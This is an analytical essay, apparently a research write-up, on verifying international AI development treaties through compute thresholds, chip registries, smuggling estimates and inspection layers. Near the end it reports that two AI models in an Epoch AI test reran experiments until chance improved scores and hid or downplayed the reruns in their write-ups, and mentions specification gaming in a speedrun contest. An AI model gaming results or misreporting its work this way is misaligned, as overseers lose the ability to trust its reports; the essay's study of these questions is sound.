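If algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, the chips needed for a fixed capability become about 15 times cheaper each year, and the power needed for a run of the same length falls 14-fold. Power then falls a hundredfold in about 21 months. Under the older estimate of threefold a year, cost falls about 4.5-fold and power about 4.2-fold each year, so a hundredfold fall in power takes a little over three years. The two hardware figures should not be multiplied together because they describe the same chips.

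A similar calculation shows why the frontier is growing while threshold-level runs shrink. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies annual gains of 1.5-fold in hardware, 2.5-fold in investment and threefold in algorithms to get about 11-fold growth in "effective compute", which it rounds down to 10-fold. Effective compute is the compute developers would have needed to make the same progress with older methods. The rise in investment pays for the giant campuses. A threshold-level run doesn't need that rise but still benefits from the gains in hardware and algorithms.

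### The level of the original GPT-4

OpenAI's original GPT-4, released in March 2023, is a useful example because many later models have matched it. Barnett does not consider existing systems catastrophically dangerous, so the example shows only how the requirements for a fixed capability fall over time.

OpenAI never published GPT-4's training compute. *Compute & Hardware*, a page on an unofficial wiki, puts it on the scale of 10^25 FLOP and gives about $100 million as the 2023 cost of a model at that level. The wiki is a weak source, but a round number is enough here. A 100-day run of 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilization would take about 9,300 Nvidia A100 chips, which use 1.28 joules per trillion operations. Doubling the chips' power to allow for the rest of the data center gives about 7 MW.

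Scher tracked this level with an index that averages ten benchmarks, on which GPT-4 scored 21.5. Between March 2023 and July 2025, eight models in the dataset each set a new record for the least compute used to score at least 20. A line fitted to those records falls 8.6-fold a year, or about 150-fold over the whole period. At that rate, a requirement of 10^25 FLOP would have fallen to somewhat under 10^23. About 29 H100s could perform 10^23 FLOP in 100 days. At the 2025 price of $26,000 each, they would cost about $750,000. The 2,900 H100s needed for a 10^25 run would have cost around $87 million at 2023 prices.

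Power falls even further if the run also moves to newer chips. Nvidia's B200 uses 0.44 joules per trillion operations, so a run of 10^23 FLOP over 100 days would draw about 25 kilowatts, including overhead. On these assumptions, a training run that needed a substantial building in 2023 would fit in about a quarter of a single modern rack.

This probably overstates the fall. A version of EXAONE 4.0 with only 1.2 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) helped shape a nearby line in Scher's data, and Scher's critic had "no idea" how to explain its result. A model that small may match GPT-4 on an index without matching it in ordinary use. The estimate is also sensitive to small changes in method. Ho and colleagues found a tenfold annual fall for models scoring between 1.4 and 1.7 on their scale, a band that includes GPT-4. When they moved the band down by 0.1, they found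 a 300-fold annual fall.

Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B is a more conservative example. Scher estimates that its training took about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a thirteenth of 10^25, and finds that it outperforms Qwen2.5-72B, which Alibaba released seven and a half months earlier and trained with about ten times as much compute. Both are well ahead of the original GPT-4 on most benchmarks. By the same calculation, training Qwen3-30B-A3B would take about 220 H100s, or around 200 kilowatts on B200s. That is far less power than in 2023, although the B200s would still fill two racks. Whichever example is more accurate, a satellite search for cooling towers would be very unlikely to find the site.

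### Lowering the threshold every year

An agreement could respond by lowering its threshold as methods improve, and several proposals allow for this. Scher and colleagues set their limit at 10^24 FLOP, slightly below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model, partly as a buffer against algorithmic progress. They would also have inspectors test models from the smaller runs that the treaty body approves, so that the body could track progress and adjust the limits. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes letting regulators revise thresholds quickly and suggests using tests of model capabilities to choose the new ones.

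The faster training efficiency improves, the more often the threshold would have to move. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals, four of which would prohibit training above a set limit. Those four limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The thousandfold gap between the strictest and loosest equals a little over six years of progress if efficiency improves threefold a year, or three years if it improves tenfold.

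Lowering the threshold keeps the rule aimed at the same capability, but it also extends the rule to more ordinary computing. Suppose an agreement starts with a limit of 10^25 FLOP and lowers it tenfold each year. At first, a violator would need about 2,900 H100s to reach the limit in 100 days. After three years the limit would be 10^22 FLOP, and three H100s could reach it in the same time. Epoch AI estimates the world's stock at 15 million H100-equivalents, enough for roughly 5,000 clusters of the first size or 5 million of the second. Most of those chips would be doing something innocent, but inspectors would need some way of knowing that. The stock is also growing, and the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is increasing 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

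The limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall too. If a dangerous capability came to need only 10^23 FLOP, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored could do the training in about six months, instead of the five years that 10^24 FLOP would take. Barnett accepts that lowering the limit would make tracking chips harder and more intrusive.

Heim and Koessler, who support compute thresholds, are unsure whether the thresholds should rise or fall. Better algorithms are a reason to lower them. But as algorithms and chips improve, more developers with modest resources can reach any given threshold, so the requirements become more burdensome and oversight costs more. That is a reason to raise the thresholds, as is evidence that the models already covered pose little risk. They reply to Hooker that a first filter can still work if its link to risk weakens gradually. This is a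 good defence of a reporting rule like the EU's, but it is much less helpful for a treaty that bans dangerous training, because a first filter cannot pick out a run that nobody reported.

Hyperdimensional also describes a dilemma for domestic regulation. If a government raises its compute threshold as the frontier advances, the rule covers only the largest companies, while smaller ones soon reach the same capabilities with less compute. If it leaves the threshold at 10^26, the rule eventually covers much of the industry. The essay therefore proposes that governments stop using compute thresholds to trigger regulation of models, except perhaps for reporting at the frontier, and rely more on existing law and technical standards. It does not offer a way to verify a treaty between rivals.

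International thresholds are also harder to change than domestic ones. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which examines chips with built-in compliance features, predicts that states will continually renegotiate their limits. It points out that no technical mechanism could stop a country with its own chip industry from ignoring a tighter limit and making unprotected chips. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, a threshold negotiated over 12 months will be ten times too high when it takes effect, unless the negotiators allow for the delay.

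Barnett would therefore try to slow algorithmic progress as well as lower the threshold. The plan in *The Closing Window* restricts research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or makes it easier to train a model across separate sites. Barnett believes some restrictions of this kind would be needed to restrain AI for more than a few months. Inspectors could track researchers and interview them regularly. There are relatively few leading experts, so a secret state program might have trouble recruiting them without anyone noticing. But states may refuse to open classified research programs to inspectors, and researchers could move to countries outside the agreement. Barnett also warns that rules for human researchers would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research.

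## The case that counting chips matters more than finding buildings

Both earlier cases concern how easily inspectors can find a site. A third view focuses on AI chips, which every training run needs, whether it fills a campus or a single room. A state can house chips in almost any building with enough power, but only a few companies design them and a few factories can make them. On this view, a verifier should count chips as they leave the factory, track them afterwards, and search for buildings mainly as a backup.

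In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart argue for tracking chips "rather than hoping to detect secret data centers", partly because "Worrying Data Centers Will Not Necessarily Be Detectable With High Reliability". If developers can spread a run over many sites, even a cluster of 5,000 chips may matter. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s draw about 6 MW, and about 500 data centers worldwide already had more than 10 MW when they wrote.

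Scher and Thiergart also argue that AI chips are a more precise target for regulation than data centers. When they wrote, AI accounted for less than 20% of data center power use. If an agreement opened every data center above 5 MW to inspection, inspectors would have to visit hundreds or thousands of them, including some that run classified government networks, and most would contain no AI chips. Finally, they argue that the chip supply chain is amenable to regulation because fewer than 20 fabrication plants are needed to produce the world's AI chips. They would still monitor data center construction, and think this might be enough for domestic regulation, but they would not rely on it against a determined state.

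Counting chips can also reveal how much is missing. Researchers who search for sites can only estimate what they have overlooked. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* compiled over 500 systems from public data and estimated that these held 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. A manufacturer, by contrast, knows how many chips it has shipped. Nvidia disclosed that by October 2025 it had shipped 4 million GPUs from its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million from its newer Blackwell generation. Epoch AI uses those totals to check its own sales model. If inspectors had a complete production record and had located 6.9 million of those 7 million GPUs, they would know that 100,000 were unaccounted for, even if they didn't know where to look for them.

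### Following a chip from the factory

Chips would be counted with a registry that records who holds each AI chip and where, from manufacture to disposal. The first entries would come from the factories. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes inspecting semiconductor plants to establish how many chips they produce.

Inspectors could check a plant's reported output against its supplies. An AI chip needs processed silicon wafers, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging that joins the two. Epoch AI estimates the world's quarterly supply of all three and calculates how much of each went into known chips. If a country declared a million chips but its plants had used enough memory for 1.2 million, the other parties could ask about the difference. Small gaps would be harder to interpret, because months can pass between making a component and selling the finished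 chip, and designers hold unsold stock.

After chips leave the factory, the registry has to track each sale. This is easier because a few companies buy most of the chips. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The other 29% is harder to track. Inspectors who had accounted for everything those five companies owned would still need to find about 95% of the rest to locate 98.5% of the total. All five companies are American, so their records would help little in counting China's chips.

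A chip registry needs to track disposal as carefully as production. Suppose the world has 60 million H100-equivalents and operators scrap 1% of them without reporting it. That would leave 600,000 unaccounted for, and inspectors could not tell whether they had been scrapped or hidden.

Many chips were sold before any registry existed. For these, Scher and Thiergart would start with declarations and physical inspections. Inspectors would visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras, mainly to make sure declared chips stay where they are. The parties could begin this immediately if they let inspectors in.

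The alternative is to check a chip's location remotely. A server sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Replies to several servers narrow the area. The method reveals only a general location, which may suit a state that wants to keep the exact site private. It also depends on keeping the chip's signing key secret. Scher and Thiergart think chips probably need better security before rivals could trust the result.

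The most recent assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published in September 2026. It covers how to enforce the US export controls that restrict sales of advanced chips to China. CSET judged the available methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. It preferred a combination of timed messages and physical inspections, which would follow up suspicious results, over video inspections, inspections by mail and inventory software. Timed messages also become cheaper relative to inspections as the number of chips grows.

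CSET concludes that such a system is affordable, at a "non-trivial cost", and would generate leads and make smuggling more expensive. But it finds "significant shortcomings" that it believes have received too little attention. It recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several changes of owner, and having a certified third party run the servers, which together would amount to much of a chip registry.

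A treaty requires a higher standard than CSET had in mind. An export control agency benefits from every smuggler it catches, because each case makes smuggling riskier for the others. A treaty partner also needs to know how many chips it has failed to locate. *Article VII*, a commentary on the chip-monitoring clause of a draft treaty, is similarly cautious about remote methods, because current technology probably has security flaws that would let chip owners bypass the monitoring.

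### Six layers of evidence

Once inspectors have located the chips, they need to know what the chips are doing. The six layers that Baker and colleagues propose are mostly ways to find this out.

| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of their work for confidential analysis | States may distrust the supplier, and may have to replace insecure chips |
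| Network taps | Jointly vetted devices compare traffic between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware beside the chips |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Inspectors probably need a separate trusted cluster to repeat samples of the work |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff privately report a narrow set of violations | Success depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices |
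| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies between accounts | Accomplices may lie without being caught |
| National intelligence | Agencies use human sources, intercepted signals and cyber operations | Third parties cannot easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues believe any one layer, fully implemented, could verify compliance by itself, with the others as backup. Built-in security features might eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but they are the hardest to introduce when countries distrust each other's suppliers.

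The sensors serve a method called compute accounting. Scher and Thiergart describe it as showing that a data center does not have enough unexplained chip-hours left for a violation. The operator declares what its chips did, and inspectors repeat a sample of the work to check the declaration. The condition is:

total chip-days − verified chip-days < chip-days needed for a forbidden run

At the 40% utilization used earlier, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 2.9 million H100-days. A site with 100,000 H100s provides 10 million H100-days in 100 days, so inspectors would need to verify just over 71% of its work to rule out such a run. At Colossus 2, with about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, they would need to verify about 98% over the same period. Inspectors therefore have to account for a much larger share of the computing at the largest sites, although those sites are the easiest to find.

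Compute accounting also can't cover chips that inspectors have never found, since a tap or a meter monitors only the equipment it is attached to. For those chips, a verifier depends more on people and intelligence. Baker and colleagues include ways to protect whistleblowers from suppression by their own state, which would matter a great deal if the state were hiding the chips. The think tank IFP recommends that US intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing in other countries without their cooperation.

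Researchers disagree somewhat about how much of this is possible today. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still finds that states could verify many agreements without speculative technology, some of them with existing hardware. Scher and Thiergart say most of the methods they examined need years of research, but they also think physical access can often replace the missing technology, so the disagreement is smaller than it sounds. A state that admits inspectors and cameras can begin sooner than one that insists on remote monitoring.

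### A strict registry and an incomplete one

MIRI's draft treaty would require owners to register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. Since April 2026, the draft has counted memory as well as speed, presumably because slower chips may still have enough memory to hold a large model. The draft also limits AI research, so it does not depend on the chip count alone.

With a limit this low, the definition of an AI chip becomes important. Scher and Thiergart borrow theirs from US export controls, which are based on a chip's total performance, its performance relative to its size, and whether the seller markets it for data centers. The government has already had to revise those criteria as chips changed. If people could pool ordinary gaming cards for a large run, inspectors might need to monitor consumer hardware, which would clearly intrude on privacy. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblowers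 or intelligence agencies would probably notice anyone trying to gather that many cards.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published a more permissive plan in July 2026. The group describes "Plan A", the scenario in its *AI 2040*, as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In this scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and to delay it until 2040. AI development continues in the meantime, but in data centers that both countries can audit.

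Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing to Plan A, summarises in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) how the two countries would get control of the chips. They would direct chip designers and factories to supply only licensed customers, and send auditors to check. They would then find the existing chips and move them to licensed sites. Most are already in huge data centers that are hard to hide, and auditors would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and its manufacturer TSMC. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would find 98.5% of existing chips.

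The estimate depends heavily on how concentrated the industry is. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise, Kokotajlo said that about 99% of the computing relevant to AI is in large data centers that their owners could declare. He put the initial cost of monitoring hardware at less than $10 billion and said each new data center would cost perhaps 0.1–1% more. At that price, money would be a minor obstacle compared with persuading either government to accept the auditors.

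The remaining 1.5% amounts to far more chips if it is a share of the world's total than if it is a share of China's, especially if China is well behind the leader. Astral Codex Ten applies the 98.5% first to all existing chips and later to China's alone. The covert-project analysis behind the plan uses the world's total, giving an 80% interval of 0.1% to 1.4% for the share of the world's AI computing that China could divert, with a year's preparation, without giving the United States unambiguous evidence.

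Plan A also has a time limit. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project with the missing 1.5% would need "somewhere north of a decade" to gain a decisive advantage. The plan is therefore meant to get what is needed from the agreement within about ten years. Astral Codex Ten also expects verification to fail once a laboratory can train a dangerous model on academic-grade equipment, and thinks this problem will become pressing within a few decades.

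### Chips that have already gone missing

US export controls offer the best evidence of how well a government can follow chips after they are sold. The Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (90% interval: 290,000 to 1.6 million). The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock, or twice the share expected to be missed under Plan A.

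Every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then reach a user in China, so Epoch AI estimated the total from both ends. On the supply side, it added up the cases in indictments and news investigations from 2024 and 2025, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this figure to account for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave an estimate of about 530,000.

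The detection rate is mostly a guess. Based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, Epoch AI assumed that journalists and authorities had noticed about a quarter of the trade, with a range from 10% to 80%. For the same set of cases, the true total would be eight times as large at 10% as at 80%.

Epoch AI estimated the demand side by multiplying the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sold. It assumed that there were between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024 and that most sold between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. After adding an allowance for buyers who avoided these sellers, it arrived at about 700,000 chips. Its final estimate combines the two methods and gives more weight to the supply side, where indictments provide specific quantities. An earlier estimate by the newsletter ChinaTalk was lower, at 452,000, but its range overlaps heavily with Epoch AI's.

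One of the cases resembles a registry check. According to press reports that Epoch AI quotes, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at its sites. The comparison was good evidence that about 50,000 chips were missing, and it required no search for hidden buildings. It was poor evidence of a violation, because it did not establish where the chips were, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none went to China.

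Records can also help after a smuggler has been caught. Epoch AI assumes a higher detection rate for chip smuggling than for some other illegal trades because identifying a repeat offender can expose earlier transactions. Such an investigation can correct a registry, but the chips may have been in use for a year or more by then.

The smuggling figure weakens the case for tracing chips through customer records. If Epoch AI is right, those records already fail to show where several hundred thousand H100-equivalents are, and American inspectors would depend on Chinese declarations and inspections in China to find them. The figure is a poor guide to how many chips China would hide under a treaty. Selling export-controlled chips is legal within China, so many of the current owners have little reason to hide them from their own government. A treaty would require China to declare the chips, and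 some would presumably turn up in ordinary data centers.

Counting chips made in China would require inspectors to have access to Chinese factories and their past production records. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reports that China still cannot make frontier AI chips at the scale or quality it wants. But China is also the largest market for chipmaking equipment. The supply chain is narrow enough to monitor today, but a treaty that starts in the 2030s may have more factories to cover.

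### What 1.5% of the world's chips could train

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) has the latest estimate of the world's stock of AI chips. It estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, of which roughly 16 million were probably running. The stock tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026, which would bring it to about 60 million by the end of this year. The second row below is therefore a projection. The third row uses the stock that Plan A's scenario assumes for the start of 2029, the year of its agreement.

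| World stock (H100-equivalents) | 1.5% of it | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | Largest run in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million, end of 2025 | 300,000 | about 10 days | 1 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 60 million, end of 2026 | 900,000 | about 3 days | 3 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 200 million, start of 2029 | 3 million | about 1 day | 1 × 10^28 FLOP |

All the rows assume 40% utilization and that every missing chip works on the same run. This overstates what a violator could do, since chips in several places would lose time communicating and some would probably be old or broken. But a 10^26 run needs about 29,000 H100s for 100 days, so even at the end of 2025 the missing share, 300,000 H100-equivalents, was ten times what a violator would have needed. By the estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), it was also about half of what SpaceXAI was using at the time and a sixth of what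 OpenAI was.

The result changes if the 1.5% applies only to China's chips. Epoch AI says the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would be roughly a third of China's total, which implies a total of about 2 million. Missing 1.5% of those would leave 30,000 undetected, almost exactly enough for one 10^26 run in 100 days. To hide 1.5% of the world's stock, China would have to hide about 15% of its own chips, which would probably be much harder than it sounds.

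The calculation can also be reversed to find how complete a registry would have to be. If the world had 60 million H100-equivalents, inspectors would have to locate more than 99.95% of them to leave too few for a 10^26 run. They would have to locate 99.995% to rule out a 10^25 run, which needs 2,900 H100s, and 99.9995% for the 10^24 limit in MIRI's draft. The last two figures would be hard to reach even with a very good registry, because of breakages, clerical errors and chips in transit. A chip count can therefore rule out a secret run at the scale of today's largest campuses with much more confidence than it can rule out a small run that crosses a fixed threshold.

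Plan A's supporters reply that crossing such a threshold is not enough to win. In *Introduction For and Reactions To Plan A*, a commenter who appears to be on the team estimates that a secret project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading laboratories had before the agreement, even after competent preparation. The project would also have to keep its staff, its chips and any use of the best legal AI models secret for years. The commenter gives it about a 10% chance of reaching the level of top human experts undetected before 2040, compared with a chance of around 50% that the agreement collapses or seriously weakens by then.

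This is a reasonable defence of an agreement meant to stop either side from racing ahead, but not of one that bans a specific dangerous capability. The supporters' 98.5% figure is also for a cautious case. In the branch of the scenario with a secret project, the project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents out of 200 million, or 0.25%. But even those chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in about six days.

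A stronger argument for counting chips is that the missing stock should stop growing once the agreement begins. If auditors in the factories account for every new chip, a violator has only the chips already missing, which wear out and which investigators can keep looking for. Suppose 300,000 H100-equivalents were missing when an agreement began at the end of 2025. If the world's stock tripled over the next year, they would make up only 0.5% of it. Searching for buildings has no similar advantage, because a violator could keep adding new ones.

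This argument favours starting an agreement early. If inspectors miss the same share of chips either way, an agreement that begins when the world has 20 million H100-equivalents leaves a tenth as many missing chips as one that begins at 200 million. The factories can start keeping better records before any treaty exists, and CSET's recommendations for export controls would already provide some of those records.

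Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because they let the same missing chips do more each year. A 10^26 run would have to become about 1,800 times more efficient to fit on 16 H100s for 100 days, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft leaves unregistered. That would take a little over three years if algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, and almost seven if it improves threefold. Both are shorter than Plan A's ten-year estimate. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic similarly objected that researchers might publish an algorithm efficient enough to make restrictions on giant data centers insufficient. Another commenter replied that Plan A includes significant efforts to slow algorithmic progress. The ten-year estimate depends on those efforts working, as well as on finding the chips.

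## Will efficiency gains continue, and do they help small runs?

The pessimistic case depends on two assumptions. The first is that researchers will keep finding more efficient training methods, and the second is that these methods will save the same share of compute for a small run in an ordinary building as for a frontier run on a giant campus. The second is less certain. If new methods mostly help the largest runs, frontier models could keep improving quickly while the threshold-level run shrinks slowly, and inspectors would have more time than the headline rates of efficiency improvement suggest.

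### When a saving depends on the size of the run

Researchers measure a new method by its compute-equivalent gain. If the old method needs C FLOP to reach some level of performance and the new one needs C / f(C), the gain is f(C). Some methods give about the same gain at every size of run, but for others the gain grows with the size of the run, which researchers call scale dependence.

In an invented example, method A has a gain of 10 at every run size. Method B's gain grows with the fourth root of the run's size, C, so f(C) = (C / 10^22)^(1/4).

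| FLOP needed with the old method | With method A | With method B |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 10^21 | 10^22 |
| 10^24 | 10^23 | about 3 × 10^23 |
| 10^26 | 10^25 | 10^25 |

A frontier developer could not distinguish method A from method B on a 10^26 FLOP run. For a run that needs 10^22 FLOP, method A would cut the compute by 90%, while method B would save nothing.

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP when a developer first reaches it, and researchers find one improvement a year. After six improvements like A, the threshold-level run would take 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 could finish in three days at 40% utilization. After six like B, it would still take about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, or 15 H100s for 100 days. Each improvement like B saves less than the one before because the run is already smaller. Scale dependence therefore slows the decline in compute, but the run still becomes far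 too small to find from orbit.

### Evidence that large runs gain the most

The main evidence for scale dependence comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a study led from MIT. The researchers tried to explain the 2024 estimate by Ho's team, which amounts to a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. They trained a small language model, changed its components back to older versions, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Together, the changes they tested gave only a 7.9-fold gain over a typical older model. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding published estimates for three other changes, including better training data, raised the total to about 76-fold, which is still 290 times smaller than the estimated gain.

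The researchers then compared two designs at several sizes: the LSTM, which was common in language models before 2017, and the transformer, which nearly all developers use today. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, they estimated that the switch to transformers gave a 352-fold efficiency gain. Developers gained another 3.7-fold at that size by giving models more training data relative to their number of parameters. The remaining changes brought the total to about 3,360-fold. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of this on a logarithmic scale, which is used because the gains multiply.

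Runs of the size that treaty drafters worry about have so far been large enough to benefit from efficiency gains. The lowest limit in MIRI's draft treaty is 10^22 FLOP, which is about where the study finds the full 3,360-fold gain. At 10^16 FLOP, the whole gain since 2012 may be only about 20-fold, but a run that small takes an H100 just 25 seconds.

Epoch AI points out that the figures for large runs also extrapolate the trend by about five orders of magnitude, since the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and under 10^17 for the LSTMs. The researchers took their estimate for better data from other work and did not cover the later stages of training.

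The study is more useful as a warning against projecting past rates forward, because developers can only switch to transformers once. Its example is a series of ever larger models that use mixture of experts, a technique that activates only part of the network for each word. Their efficiency gain grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but stays at twofold when measured against ordinary transformers. A violator in the 2030s will presumably start from a transformer, so it cannot gain from the switch again. However, the compute needed for a fixed score has also fallen quickly among models released since 2023, nearly all of which are transformers, so something other than the switch must be reducing it.

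*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) sorts well-known improvements into compute-dependent and compute-independent ones, and tests a few at two sizes of nanoGPT, a small open-source language model. Three compute-independent changes together gave a gain of up to 3.5-fold. The compute-dependent change tested, multi-query attention, made the smaller model worse and roughly broke even in the larger one. This is weak evidence of scale dependence, because developers use multi-query attention mainly to save memory when running a model, and the experiment measured only training.

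Their review of earlier research is more informative. They estimate gains of 20- to 50-fold for the transformer and about sevenfold for mixture of experts, and class both as compute-dependent. But the 20-fold figure comes from a 2017 translation model that took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP to train, a run that one H100 could repeat in under three hours. So an improvement that depends on scale can still help runs that almost any laboratory can afford.

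### What has happened to small models

Small models provide the most direct evidence of whether small runs have benefited from efficiency gains. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) examines 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It estimates how much of each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, came from its training compute, from progress shared across the field, and from know-how specific to its developer.

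At the frontier, 80–90% of performance came from compute. Below the frontier, efficiency mattered far more. Developers first reached a score of 15%, corrected for guessing, in January 2023 with a little over 10^23 FLOP. By early 2025, a major developer had matched that score with about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, a 50-fold fall in roughly two years. One H100 could do that much training in about 73 days. When Mertens and colleagues included smaller developers, the fall was close to 8,000-fold, though they mention this figure only in passing. A score of 15% is very low, so the result does not show that the compute needed for a dangerous capability would fall as quickly. But a 50-fold fall is about sevenfold a year, which is within the range of the headline estimates, and it occurred in runs of the size that pessimists worry about.

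An experiment with much smaller runs found slower progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained models on combinations of representative public training recipes and public text collections, one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025, and compared the results on ten fairly easy tests. At 10^19 FLOP, better data gave a 12-fold efficiency gain over the whole period and better models a 3.7-fold gain. Using the newest recipe and data together improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in six years. The older estimates were much higher, at threefold a year.

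Patel and Han suggest that some of the missing gains appear only in larger runs, which would fit the MIT study's findings. They also expect better data to matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from poor text as well as good. If they are right, better data, the biggest source of progress in their experiment, helps small runs more, so the dependence of gains on scale partly helps the violator.

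Their experiment also left out synthetic data and distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of the original's capabilities and took about 3% of the compute to train. Distillation cannot take a developer beyond the best existing models, but a violator doing a threshold-level run only needs to match one, and could use distillation if it had access to that model's outputs. This is a reason to expect small runs to keep gaining even if most new algorithms help large ones more. It is also a reason for an agreement to restrict access to models with dangerous capabilities, as well as the compute for training them.

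The annual rate of efficiency gains is still uncertain. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that compute requirements might fall faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21, but they had too little data to test this and assumed the same rate at every size. Efficiency also varies between individual models. Mertens and colleagues found that, even after allowing for date and developer, models near the top of the range turned compute into test scores 41 times more efficiently than those near the bottom. An inspector who knew the field's average efficiency could therefore still be wrong by more than tenfold about a particular run.

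### AI systems that do AI research

The trend could speed up if AI systems take over much of the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside look at how far this has gone. Staff from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimates that the capabilities of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 19 months (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

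METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers.

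These figures describe how fast one company's models improve, so they do not directly measure how fast a threshold-level run shrinks. But even a modest acceleration could have a large effect. In Ho and colleagues' statistical model, if training recipes improved twice as fast and nothing else changed, a sixfold annual fall in compute would become roughly 35-fold. The true effect would be smaller if AI researchers mostly found improvements for large runs, which is presumably what their employers want.

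But AI systems still seem poor at inventing training methods on their own. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test by Epoch AI in which two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, tried to match a recent human innovation they had never seen. That method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. Each AI had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, adjusted for the extra time Sol's method took, and apparently did so by copying older techniques. Fable 5 achieved nothing useful. Both models reran near-identical experiments until chance produced a better score, then hid or played down the reruns in their write-ups.

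The human paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, yet they still fell short of its result. This suggests that they have trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them. The evidence comes from a single task, though, and Owen and Bye describe recent progress as exceptionally fast.

METR's and Epoch AI's findings are compatible, because AI can greatly speed up researchers even if it can't replace them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* reports that AI systems at the companies now write code and run experiments, while people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. A small secret project could get the same help from any capable model it could use.

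AI systems have done better in contests to train very small models quickly. According to *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, Claude Fable found new ways to speed up the training of a small image classifier. Earlier models had made mostly marginal changes, such as shortening the training schedule. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports 153 unsupervised attempts by 18 models to improve part of nanoGPT's training method, some lasting up to eight days. Prime Intellect doubts that methods from such contests would carry over to real models. But each attempt used only eight H200s, which are about as fast as H100s, so a cluster that size would be legal and unmonitored even under MIRI's draft.

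### What could slow the gains

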